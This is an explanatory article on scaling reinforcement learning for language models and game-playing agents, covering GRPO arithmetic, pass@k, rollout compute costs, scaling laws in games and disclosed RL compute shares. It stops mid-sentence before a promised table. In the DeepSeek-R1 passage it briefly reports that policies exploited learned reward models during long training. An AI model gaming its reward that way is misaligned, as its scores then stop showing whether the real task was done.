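# Scaling reinforcement learning and what it could mean for AI progress

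## What is reinforcement learning, and what does scaling it mean?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is machine learning by trial and error. The system acts, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Researchers developed many of its methods on games and simulated robots. Since OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, AI companies have used rapidly growing amounts of computation to apply them to language models. Scaling RL means giving this process more computation, more tasks or a larger model, in the hope that performance improves predictably.

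### Policy, environment, rollout, reward

The policy is the model itself, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next action. For a language model, the actions are tokens, the words and word fragments it reads and writes. The environment consists of a task, the tools the model may use, and a grader that scores the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe some typical environments. In one, the model gets a code repository with a bug, and the grader runs the repository's tests. In another, it gets a copy of Airbnb's website and has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. A rollout is one complete attempt, from prompt to score, and the score is the reward.

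Most RL on language models uses some version of the policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reduces it to one line, which in its most common form reads:

Δθ ∝ A × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, s for the text so far, and a for the token the model chose. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely. A is the advantage, which is how much better the attempt scored than an average attempt would have. A positive advantage makes the token more likely, a negative one makes it less likely, and an advantage of zero has no effect.

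Subtracting the average from each reward makes each update much less noisy without changing the expected update. On an easy problem, nearly every attempt earns a reward, so training on raw rewards would make nearly every attempt more likely, and noise would hide the useful differences between them.

### How RL differs from imitation

The other main ways of training a language model are forms of imitation. Next-token prediction adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token in existing text more probable. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does the same with a smaller set of chosen examples, each a prompt with a good answer. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) expresses these methods and RL in a single formula, in which every token has a coefficient. The coefficient is always 1 in next-token prediction and SFT, so the model learns every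 token equally, good or bad. In RL, it depends on the reward and may be negative.

In RL the model also writes its own training data, so people need to supply only a way to check solutions, not solutions to copy. The data also change as the model does. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, isolates the effect of this change by comparing two ways of fine-tuning a model. One used correct answers sampled from a frozen early copy of the model, and the other used correct answers sampled from the current model as it trained. The two methods performed about equally early in training, but the second was clearly ahead later, presumably because the frozen copy's answers were by then very different from what the current model would write.

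The drawback is that RL provides little feedback per token. Next-token prediction has a target for every token, while the usual form of RL gives one score for a whole answer, which may run to thousands of tokens. As *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) points out, every token in the answer then shares the same advantage. If an answer contains a mistake but still ends correctly, training reinforces the mistake as much as the step that corrected it.

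### How a language model is made

Most developers publish little about their training, but the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of the development of a model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. Olmo 3 learned to predict 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers, code and other text. Two shorter stages followed, one on selected high-quality material and one on long documents. The three stages together took about 47 days. The result is a base model, which continues text competently but has had little training in following instructions.

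SFT came next, on about 2.25 million prompts with answers. Other language models had written many of those answers, along with their reasoning. This training took around two days.

The next stage is training on preferences. In the classic version, RL from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they would prefer. RL then trains the policy to score higher on the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. The Olmo team used a shortcut, direct preference optimisation, which learns from the pairs directly, without a reward model or new rollouts. The team made its 200,000 pairs by setting answers from a strong model against answers from a weak one, without human judges.

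The last stage is RL with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards that a program can check. Olmo 3 trained on about 105,000 prompts. The grader compared final answers in mathematics with reference answers, ran tests on code, and checked each constraint in instructions such as a word limit. Open-ended chat has no such check, so another language model scored each response between 0 and 1. The final RL runs took about five days.

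Developers vary this order. For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek first applied RL with verifiable rewards directly to a base model, without SFT. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition. But its output mixed languages and was hard to read, so for the released model DeepSeek alternated SFT and RL, using each twice. It did not use learned reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during long training (reward hacking, which a later section covers).

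### One update, with numbers

The DeepSeek models used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Many later systems use it or a close variant. GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimisation, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an average attempt would do. GRPO replaces that network by sampling a group of answers to the same problem and comparing each answer's score with the group's average.

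Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem, and two are right. Right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. The advantage of an answer is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

- for a right answer, (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
- for a wrong answer, (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The update makes every token of the two right answers more likely, with weight 1.73, and every token of the six wrong ones less likely, with weight 0.58. GRPO also clips the update, so that a single batch cannot move any token's probability very far in the direction the advantage favours. Other results for the same group of eight would give these advantages:

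| Right answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | – |

Dividing by the standard deviation gives a large push to a lone success on a hard problem. It does the same for a lone failure on an easy one, which is less obviously desirable, so some developers leave the division out. Lambert notes that rare successes on hard problems then count for less, and those may be the most instructive cases. The choice may not matter much, since Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried three ways of normalising in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* and got similar performance from all of them.

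In the top and bottom rows, all eight answers are wrong or all eight are right, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing, even though generating the answers took just as much compute. Tasks therefore have to be neither too hard nor too easy for the model, and the right difficulty changes as the model improves. For the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues had the model attempt each problem eight times before RL began and removed those it solved more than 62.5% of the time. While training the larger model, they discarded groups of answers with identical rewards and sampled others to fill the batch. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model solves at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. One suggested retiring a task once the model solves it around 70% of the time.

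### Pass@1 and pass@k

Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k is the share that it solves in at least one of k attempts. For a single problem that the model gets right with probability p, and with independent attempts,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all k attempts fail. The measure became standard through Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, who tested an early OpenAI programming model called Codex. They show three problems on which one attempt succeeds with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. By the formula, ten attempts would solve the second problem 84% of the time and the third only 5% of the time. A hundred attempts would raise the third to 39%.

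Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. With p = 0.288 and k = 100, the formula predicts almost 100%. That prediction is too high because the formula applies to each problem separately, and p is close to zero for a group of problems.

Nobody knows p exactly, and plugging an estimate from a few attempts into the formula gives a biased answer. Chen and colleagues instead generate n attempts, count the number that are correct, c, and calculate the chance that k attempts drawn from the n include at least one correct one. With two correct out of eight and k = 4, this gives 0.79, while the plain formula with p = 0.25 gives 0.68.

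The same arithmetic applies to GRPO. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, only 15% of groups of eight rollouts contain a success, and the other 85% provide no learning signal. With groups of 64, 73% contain a success, but each group requires eight times as many samples.

### Units of compute and logarithmic axes

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication of two numbers. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the chip on which most AI training runs. The main Olmo 3 project had 1,024 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about 56 days, or roughly 1.38 million GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. After the first release, the team continued the RL run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, which adds about 113,000 GPU-hours.

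The conversion between GPU-hours and FLOP depends on how fully the GPU is used. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second in the number format that Olmo 3 used. In pretraining, the team got about 41% of that peak, so each GPU-hour provided around 1.5 × 10^18 FLOP. On other work, a GPU-hour may provide much less.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts performance from compute, data or model size. For example, Chen and colleagues found that their models' error in predicting code was proportional to model size raised to the power −0.13, so each tenfold increase in parameters cut the remaining error by about 26%.

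Graphs of such results nearly always have a logarithmic axis, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications, so the step from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours is as wide as the step from 10,000 to 100,000. A straight rising line on such a graph means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours adds ten points to a test score, the next ten points take 90,000 more GPU-hours, ten times as many as the 9,000 added in the first step. A score that cannot exceed 100% must also flatten eventually, and Khatri and colleagues fit S-shaped curves to RL results.

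### What there is to scale

The computation spent on rollouts is roughly training steps × problems per step × rollouts per problem × tokens per rollout × computation per token. A developer can raise any of these factors.

- Training steps: DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through 10,400, each with 32 problems and 16 rollouts per problem, which makes about 5.3 million rollouts.
- Rollouts per problem, or problems per step: larger groups find rare successes, and larger batches make each update less noisy.
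- Rollout length: *DeepSeekMath* capped answers at 1,024 tokens. A year later DeepSeek let R1-Zero write 65,536, and both accuracy and answer length jumped at the step where it doubled the cap to that figure.
- Model size: this raises the computation for every token, in rollouts and updates alike.

The number and variety of tasks determine how long it is worth raising the factors in the product, though they are not factors themselves. Khatri and colleagues had about 52,000 mathematics problems to train on, so using more compute meant repeating the same problems. Past some point, a model solves most of its tasks, and more groups of attempts receive identical rewards.

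Scaling RL uses more compute during training, whereas inference scaling lets the finished model use more compute on each task, by thinking longer or trying several times. The two interact, since RL on long rollouts tends to produce a model that writes long answers when people use it.

### Why rollouts take most of the compute

A GPU can process all the tokens of a passage in parallel during pretraining, because the text already exists. In a rollout, the model must write each token before it can start on the next, and the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory for every token. *SortedRL* (2026) explains that memory speed, rather than arithmetic speed, therefore limits how fast the model can generate text. The problem is worse for reasoning models, because their answers can run from 10,000 to over 100,000 tokens.

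Answers also differ in length, and a simple system waits for the slowest one in each batch before moving on. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports that, for a model with 7 billion parameters, half the answers in a batch were complete within 13 seconds and 99% within 30, but the whole batch took about 88 seconds. Rollouts took 58–71% of the time in each training step. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports a share of 64–82% on other set-ups, rising with the maximum answer length.

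The usual remedy is to split the GPUs into one group that generates rollouts continuously and another that updates the weights. For the larger Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues used 20 machines for generation and 8 for training, and the training machines still spent 75% of their time waiting for data. They estimate that generation used about five times as much compute as training, and about fourteen times as much for the smaller model. With this split, some rollouts come from a slightly outdated policy, which can harm learning. The Olmo team limited this problem by sending new weights to the generating machines while they were still writing answers, and reports up to four times the throughput with no loss of accuracy.

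Chips that generate rollouts spend much of their time moving data to and from memory, so a GPU-hour of RL usually involves fewer FLOP than a GPU-hour of pretraining. RL is therefore a larger share of a model's training when measured in GPU-hours than in FLOP.

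## Why did more compute and data help RL in games and simulators?

A computer can play a board game against itself millions of times and score every game without error, so games were the first place where researchers could put very large amounts of compute into RL and see the results.

### From AlphaGo Zero to AlphaStar

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's leading Go players, in March 2016. It had learned first from human games and then from games against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how it started from random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. It then won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had beaten Lee. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. This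 version beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11.

AlphaZero applied almost the same algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017) used 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to update the network, so rollouts took most of the hardware here too. In chess, AlphaZero overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training. After nine hours and 44 million training games, it played 100 games against Stockfish without losing. But each game needed its own network, since a network trained on chess cannot play Go well (see the textbook *Learning to Play*, 2026).

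Researchers next turned to video games such as Dota 2, a team game in which players see only part of the map. One match takes about 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 moves in Go. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained OpenAI Five over ten months with about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. It beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and later won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. The team then trained a new agent from scratch with the final code and settings. The new agent used a fifth of the compute and won over 98% of its games against the original. Much of the original compute was evidently needed because the game, the code and the model changed during training.

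DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of rated human players in the strategy game StarCraft II, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). Unlike AlphaGo Zero, it learned from human games as well as its own. The Register (2019) reported that it trained on 384 of Google's TPU chips for 44 days, which would have cost an outside customer about $3.2 million. An earlier version trained for 14 days, and each agent played up to 200 years of StarCraft in that time, according to DeepMind figures quoted by the technology site bit-tech.

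### Why more play kept helping

Silver and Schrittwieser's team suspected that imitating people could cap a system's skill, because such a system depends on what people have already done. They compared their self-play network with one of the same design trained to predict experts' moves. The network trained on expert moves was stronger at first and remained better at predicting what experts would play, but the self-play network was beating it within 24 hours. The rules alone determine who wins a game, so the reward does not favor playing like people.

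Self-play also keeps the opponent's skill matched to the player's. A beginner who loses all eight games to a champion learns as little as a language model trained with GRPO does from a problem it gets wrong in all eight attempts. Against a copy of itself, a player wins about half its games at every level of skill, and the opponent improves whenever the player does. But strategies can beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a policy that plays only against its latest version may lose the ability to beat older styles. To reduce this risk, OpenAI Five played 20% of its games against earlier versions, and AlphaStar trained in a league of agents with different strategies.

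The board-game programs also benefited from search. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero used its neural network to guide a tree search through 1,600 continuations. The search usually found better moves than the network alone would have chosen. Training pushed the network towards the search's choices, and the improved network made the next search stronger. The search's choices gave the network a target for every move, which provided much more information than one result per game.

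The size of the search's contribution shows up in Elo ratings. Elo is a scale on which the gap between two players, d, gives the stronger one's expected share of wins:

expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

After its 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. A 200-point lead means winning about 76% of the time.

Finally, more play makes each update more reliable. An update is an estimate from a sample of games, and four times as many independent samples halve its random error. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) measured a noise scale, roughly the batch size beyond which extra samples help much less. For full five-a-side Dota it was at least 10 million, higher than for a one-against-one version with fewer possible situations. When Berner and colleagues made their batches eight times larger, the agent reached the same skill about 2.5 times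 as fast, so training took less time but used about three times as much compute in total. This test covered only early training, and the team suspected that the benefit grows later.

The agent also needed a steady supply of new games. In the same experiments, using each piece of data two or three times could halve the speed of learning, and using it eight times could prevent the agent from becoming competent at all. Learning also slowed significantly when the data came from a policy about eight versions old, a delay of only a few minutes in a run of many months. Extra compute therefore helped by generating more new games.

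### A cheap simulator and an exact score

These systems needed far more practice than people do. Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, estimated how well an infinitely large network would play one-against-one Dota after 5 billion interactions. They thought a person would reach the same level in 50 to 500 hours, with 100 to 1,000 times less play. The comparison is rough and favors people, who start with plenty of relevant knowledge. But a system that needs this much practice also needs a simulator that costs very little to run.

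AlphaZero had an ideal simulator because it had the exact rules of the game, which it used to work out the position after any sequence of moves and to score the result. Dota was harder to simulate. A game could take up to two hours, and the team gave the agent tables of numbers instead of images because rendering the screen for every training game would have required many times more compute.

Even an exact score can come too rarely to learn from. Winning or losing comes only at the end of a Dota match, so the team added rewards for things like collecting resources. People who knew the game chose these rewards by hand at the start of the project, and Berner and colleagues describe them as important for successful training.

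Both conditions are harder to meet outside games. The RL researcher Seohong Park (2025) estimates in *Q-learning is not yet scalable* that a real robot, with a person always there to reset it, would need more than several months to generate as many samples as RL on a language model uses.

### How predictable were the gains?

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero agents on Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex suits this kind of study because the board can be any size. Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two games in three. Adding a row and a column to the board multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by seven, and results on small boards predicted those on larger ones well. Training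 took about 500 GPU-hours in total.

Jones also found that more training could make up for less search during play, and vice versa. An agent with ten times the training compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search to reach the same rating.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found similar trends in Connect Four and Pentago. In a third game, Oware, the rating also rose steadily with compute, but more slowly.

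Strength is easy to measure in two-player games, because Elo ratings are based on who beats whom. Single-player games usually report the average return, the average total reward per game, and Hilton and colleagues explain why this is misleading. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, the agent earns 1 point for each enemy it destroys and 10 for reaching the end of the level. Averaging 5 or 10 points takes some skill at aiming and dodging, but going from there to 15 or 20 takes little more skill. A graph of average return against compute will bend at such points even if the agent's skill grows smoothly.

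"Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning" measures an agent by the least compute needed to train any model in the same family to the same return. In StarPilot, two similar games and one-against-one Dota, this measure, called intrinsic performance, rose as a power law with model size and amount of play. It helps a developer divide a compute budget between a larger network and more play, but it cannot forecast the score a larger budget will produce, because the formula does not include the score.

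Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) set out to make that forecast in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They used the learning algorithm A2C, an older relative of PPO, on StarPilot and on Craftax, a game of survival and dungeon exploration. Both games generate new levels automatically.

The team first searched for the best batch size and learning rate at budgets from 10^14 to 10^17 FLOP, trying 49 combinations on each of four network sizes at every budget. The best batch size grew steadily with compute, while the best learning rate hardly changed. The team then used these settings to train networks of many sizes at each of several fixed budgets, training each network ten times with different random seeds. In both games, when the budget was ten times larger, the best network was about 2.7 times as large, which left enough compute for about 3.7 times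 as much play.

Zheng and colleagues set up a tournament to get Elo ratings from single-player games. Every trained agent played the same reserved set of levels. For each pair of agents, the one with the higher return on a level won that level, and a tie counted as half a win. A random policy had a rating of zero. Elo rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. Average return extrapolated worse than Elo in StarPilot, and in Craftax it did not follow a straight line even within the fitted range.

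In Craftax, each tenfold increase in compute added about 224 Elo. By the formula above, the stronger agent's expected share of wins is 1 / (1 + 10^(−224/400)) = 1 / 1.275, or about 78%. Doubling compute adds 67 Elo, so the stronger agent wins about 60% of levels. In StarPilot, a tenfold increase added 241 Elo, which means winning about 80% of levels. These gains are smaller than the 500 Elo in Hex, but Elo points are hard to compare across games because luck and ties affect how often the better player wins.

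The team fitted the lines on budgets up to 10^17 FLOP and then tested them with ten and a hundred times as much:

| Game | Compute (FLOP) | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 10^18 | 1,152 | 1,111 | −41 |
| StarPilot | 10^19 | 1,393 | 1,312 | −80 |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043 | 2,088 | +45 |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,267 | 2,186 | −81 |

At the largest budget, agents in both games scored about 80 Elo below the forecast. An agent that far below its forecast would win about 39% of levels against one that met it. The runs did as well as the formula predicts for slightly less than half their compute. Part of the shortfall may come from the choice of network, because the team tried several sizes at 10^18 and took the best, but at 10^19 trained only the size its formula recommended. Returns may also be starting to diminish, but one data point per game at that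 scale is not enough to tell. OpenAI Five used more than 6,000 times as much compute as the largest budget here.

The big Craftax run also set a record on the benchmark, earning 54.0% of the maximum possible reward, up from the previous best published result of 20.6%. The new agent trained on 135 billion frames and the old one on 4 billion, so the record shows what a large, well-divided compute budget can do but is little evidence of how well the agent learns from limited experience.

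### When more compute did not help

The trend in Craftax was not perfectly smooth. A larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, fell behind it at 3 × 10^14, and led again at 10^15. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the game's design. Agents first learn to fight enemies, which is easy and earns rewards. Later they learn to enter the dungeon, which earns more, and they stop fighting on the first level because the way in is already open. Because the new skill replaces the old one, the agent needs no extra capacity, and the smaller network does better because it can train on more play with the same compute. They liken this to ray interference, in which one source of reward drowns out the learning signal from another. The explanation is a conjecture, though the agents' success rates at the two skills fit it. They conclude that a single scaling law may not hold for every environment.

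Larger networks have also underperformed in other settings. In Oware, Neumann and Gros's largest networks failed to train well, and smaller ones performed best at every compute budget. Hilton and colleagues found that, except in a toy task, the best network for a given amount of compute was smaller in RL than in models that predict text or images, sometimes by several orders of magnitude.

In other cases, the agent stops improving. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) studies such plateaus in PPO, which collects a batch of rollouts, makes many small weight updates on it, and repeats. The paper treats each full cycle as a single step towards a better policy, in a direction that is partly noise. If the steps are too large for the amount of noise, the policy jumps around a good solution without settling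 on it.

Researchers tested whether overly large training steps were causing policies to plateau, using 512 simulated robot bodies that had to learn to move. Policies that had stopped improving were still changing a lot from one cycle to the next, which suggests they had not simply run out of things to learn. When the researchers made each step smaller by keeping a stuck policy closer to its recent versions, it started improving again and caught up with policies that had taken small steps all along. Loosening this constraint brought the plateau back.

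Running more copies of the environment in parallel reduces the noise in each update and, in standard PPO, also makes the update steps smaller relative to the data. Beukman and colleagues tried this in Kinetix, a large collection of randomly generated physics puzzles. With the usual set-up, performance stopped improving before 10 billion steps of experience and then got worse. With over a million parallel environments, 512 times the usual number, it kept improving up to a trillion steps. The evidence covers only tasks with frequent rewards. Where rewards are rare, an agent may be stuck because it has never found a success, and less noisy updates would not necessarily fix that.

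Park's argument concerns a different family of methods. The systems described so far learn mainly from fresh games played by the current policy or a recent version of it. Q-learning can use data from any source, however old, which would be valuable for robots. It trains a network, Q(s, a), to estimate the total future reward after taking action a in situation s. Each estimate moves towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

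where r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. The second term is the network's own estimate for the best next action. Any error in it passes into the estimate for the step before, then into the one before that, and so on. Park argues that over a long task these errors build up until more data and larger networks can no longer remove them.

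In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) tested four standard methods on simulated manipulation, puzzle and maze tasks, some taking over 1,000 steps. The methods learned from up to a billion recorded examples, 1,000 times the usual amount. None solved all the tasks, even with larger networks, longer training or different settings.

Shortening the chain of estimates did help. One way to do this is to add up the real rewards over many steps before using the network's estimate. Adding up 50 steps at a time, for example, cuts the chain in a 1,000-step task from 1,000 links to 20. This improvement is better evidence for Park's explanation than the failures of the four methods are, because one of those methods, contrastive RL, failed even though it does not learn from its own estimates in this way. Park thinks that such fixes only postpone the problem.

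By comparison, methods that use fresh data seem to handle long tasks better. Hilton and colleagues artificially lengthened the delay over which a simple image-labelling agent had to assign credit for rewards. The amount of practice it needed grew roughly linearly with the delay, so longer delays slowed learning but didn't prevent it. Their task left out exploration, though, and the need to explore can make long tasks much harder.

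The replies to Park mostly accept that long tasks are the difficulty. *Notes on Q-Learning Scalability*, a later blog post, describes the same build-up of error. In an online discussion of *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025), one commenter argued that a bigger cause is the number of possible situations, which usually grows exponentially with the length of a task. In the commenter's view, Q-learning has to cover all of them, while a method that learns from its own fresh attempts needs to cover only those it is likely to meet. If so, better estimates alone would not be enough. Park's later *RL without TD learning* (2025) replaces the step-by-step chain with a divide-and-conquer method and reports that it scales well to long tasks.

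## How much RL do language models get, and what has it bought?

All of OpenAI Five's training compute, about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP, was used for RL. A language model gets its RL after a pretraining run that is usually much larger, so researchers tend to express RL compute as a share of pretraining compute. Both figures are hard to find because AI companies generally keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The public record consists of two fairly well documented open models, a few ratios, and a chart without numbers.

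### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI gave no compute figure for o1, the model that set off the current growth in 2024. Its launch charts, discussed in a later section, have no numbers on the compute axis. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it said it had increased training compute by another order of magnitude. Khatri and colleagues take this to mean that RL compute rose more than tenfold. OpenAI's figure is a round number, and nobody outside the company knows the starting amount.

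DeepSeek's figures are firmer. R1-Zero took about 100,000 GPU-hours of RL on Nvidia's H800 chips, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of pretraining compute. Pretraining the base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 2.66 million GPU-hours on the same type of chip, so the two are comparable, at least in GPU time.

In arithmetic operations the share is much smaller. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token and generating text takes 2. Pretraining therefore needed about

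6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million rollouts. Suppose they averaged 10,000 tokens, which is only a round guess, for a total of 53 billion tokens. Writing them and then learning from them would have needed about

(2 + 6) × 37 billion × 53 billion = 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP

That is 0.5% of pretraining, and less than OpenAI Five used. It also implies that the chips performed only about 4% of the operations they could have during the RL run. A rate this low is plausible. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15–35% for pretraining on this type of chip. For RL they give 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another, so any conversion between the two units is quite uncertain.

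There are also figures for the Olmo 3 project. If the larger model's five-day RL run used as many GPUs as the later extension, it took about 27,000 GPU-hours, roughly 2% of the time spent on the three pretraining stages. The extension brought RL's total to about 12% of pretraining time. DeepSeek had reached a similar level by December 2025, when it reported that the post-training budget for its V3.2 model (covering everything after pretraining) was more than 10% of the cost of pretraining.

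Two companies have suggested much higher shares. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart on which the bar for RL was about as tall as the bar for pretraining. The chart had no scale, and xAI did not say what the bars measured. If the bars showed GPU-hours, and the chips ran at 41% of their peak in pretraining (as they did for Olmo 3) and 5% in RL, equal bars would mean that RL used about an eighth as many FLOP as pretraining.

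The other company is Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* states that the company scaled RL "20x further on the same pretrained model" as Composer 1, and that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model. If nearly all of that post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL used at least 5% as much compute as its pretraining. Outsiders cannot check the claim because the announcement gives no FLOP or GPU-hours and does not name the base model. Post-training compute can also exceed pretraining compute more easily when the base model is small or was trained with little compute, so the ratio alone does not show whether Cursor used a lot of RL by the standards of OpenAI or Anthropic.

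Cursor built its next two models, Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining followed by large-scale RL. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks for the newer model. Compute did not necessarily grow in proportion, because developers can vary the number of rollouts per task.

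In date order, these figures rise from a few percent of pretraining in early 2025 to more than 100% about a year later. But they come from different companies and use different units, and the best-documented ones are the lowest. We can safely say that RL compute has grown roughly tenfold or more within several model families, but how close it has come to pretraining at the leading companies is still a guess.

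### How much compute is there in total?

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, each used less than 10^26 FLOP of total training compute, and many used considerably less. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, and his fellow co-founder Sam McCandlish both said this, according to the Chinese AI outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

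The figure appears to include RL. backslashN (2026) reports in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish confirmed this on social media. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and that Opus 5.5 probably did too.

So for most of these models the limit caps RL at 10^26 FLOP, about 6,000 times the estimate for R1-Zero above. It doesn't tell us how the compute was split between pretraining and RL. If a model used 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 2 × 10^25 for RL, again at 41% of peak speed for pretraining and 5% for RL, pretraining would take about 54 million hours on H100 chips and RL about 111 million. RL would be a fifth of the operations but two-thirds of the GPU time, so a company could truthfully describe the model's training as mostly pretraining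 or mostly RL, depending on the measure.

Training runs for released models are also a small part of what a company spends on research. Denain and Wu compared three developers:

| Company | Spending on research compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

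The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from the documents the two Chinese companies filed when they went public. The costs of the final runs are estimates, and some are rough. A single video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's training total, and its cost could plausibly be anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, close to the other two companies' shares. These are shares of spending, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the money.

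The disclosed figures for RL therefore leave out a lot, because they include the run that produced the released model but not the trial runs in which a team tested its tasks, graders and settings. According to 机器之心, Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, even though single training runs are smaller than outsiders thought. His reasons include RL, experiments and synthetic data.

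AI companies may release more data on this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* that Anthropic chose this measure partly because compute is one of the easier inputs to verify. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators monitor the numbers from inside the company, which would make them more reliable than any figures available so far.

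### Models with nearly equal pretraining loss

A fairer way to measure what RL has achieved is to compare models whose base models are about equally good. OpenAI and Anthropic published the data for this comparison in late 2026. Comparing an old model with a new one doesn't help much, because the new one usually has a better base model as well.

Both companies released the pretraining loss of their models over several years. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that this loss does not depend on RL, because it describes the model before that stage. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A loss of 0.904 means that the model typically gave the right token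 a probability of e^−0.904, or about 40%.

Anthropic also published scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. 机器之心 gives these figures:

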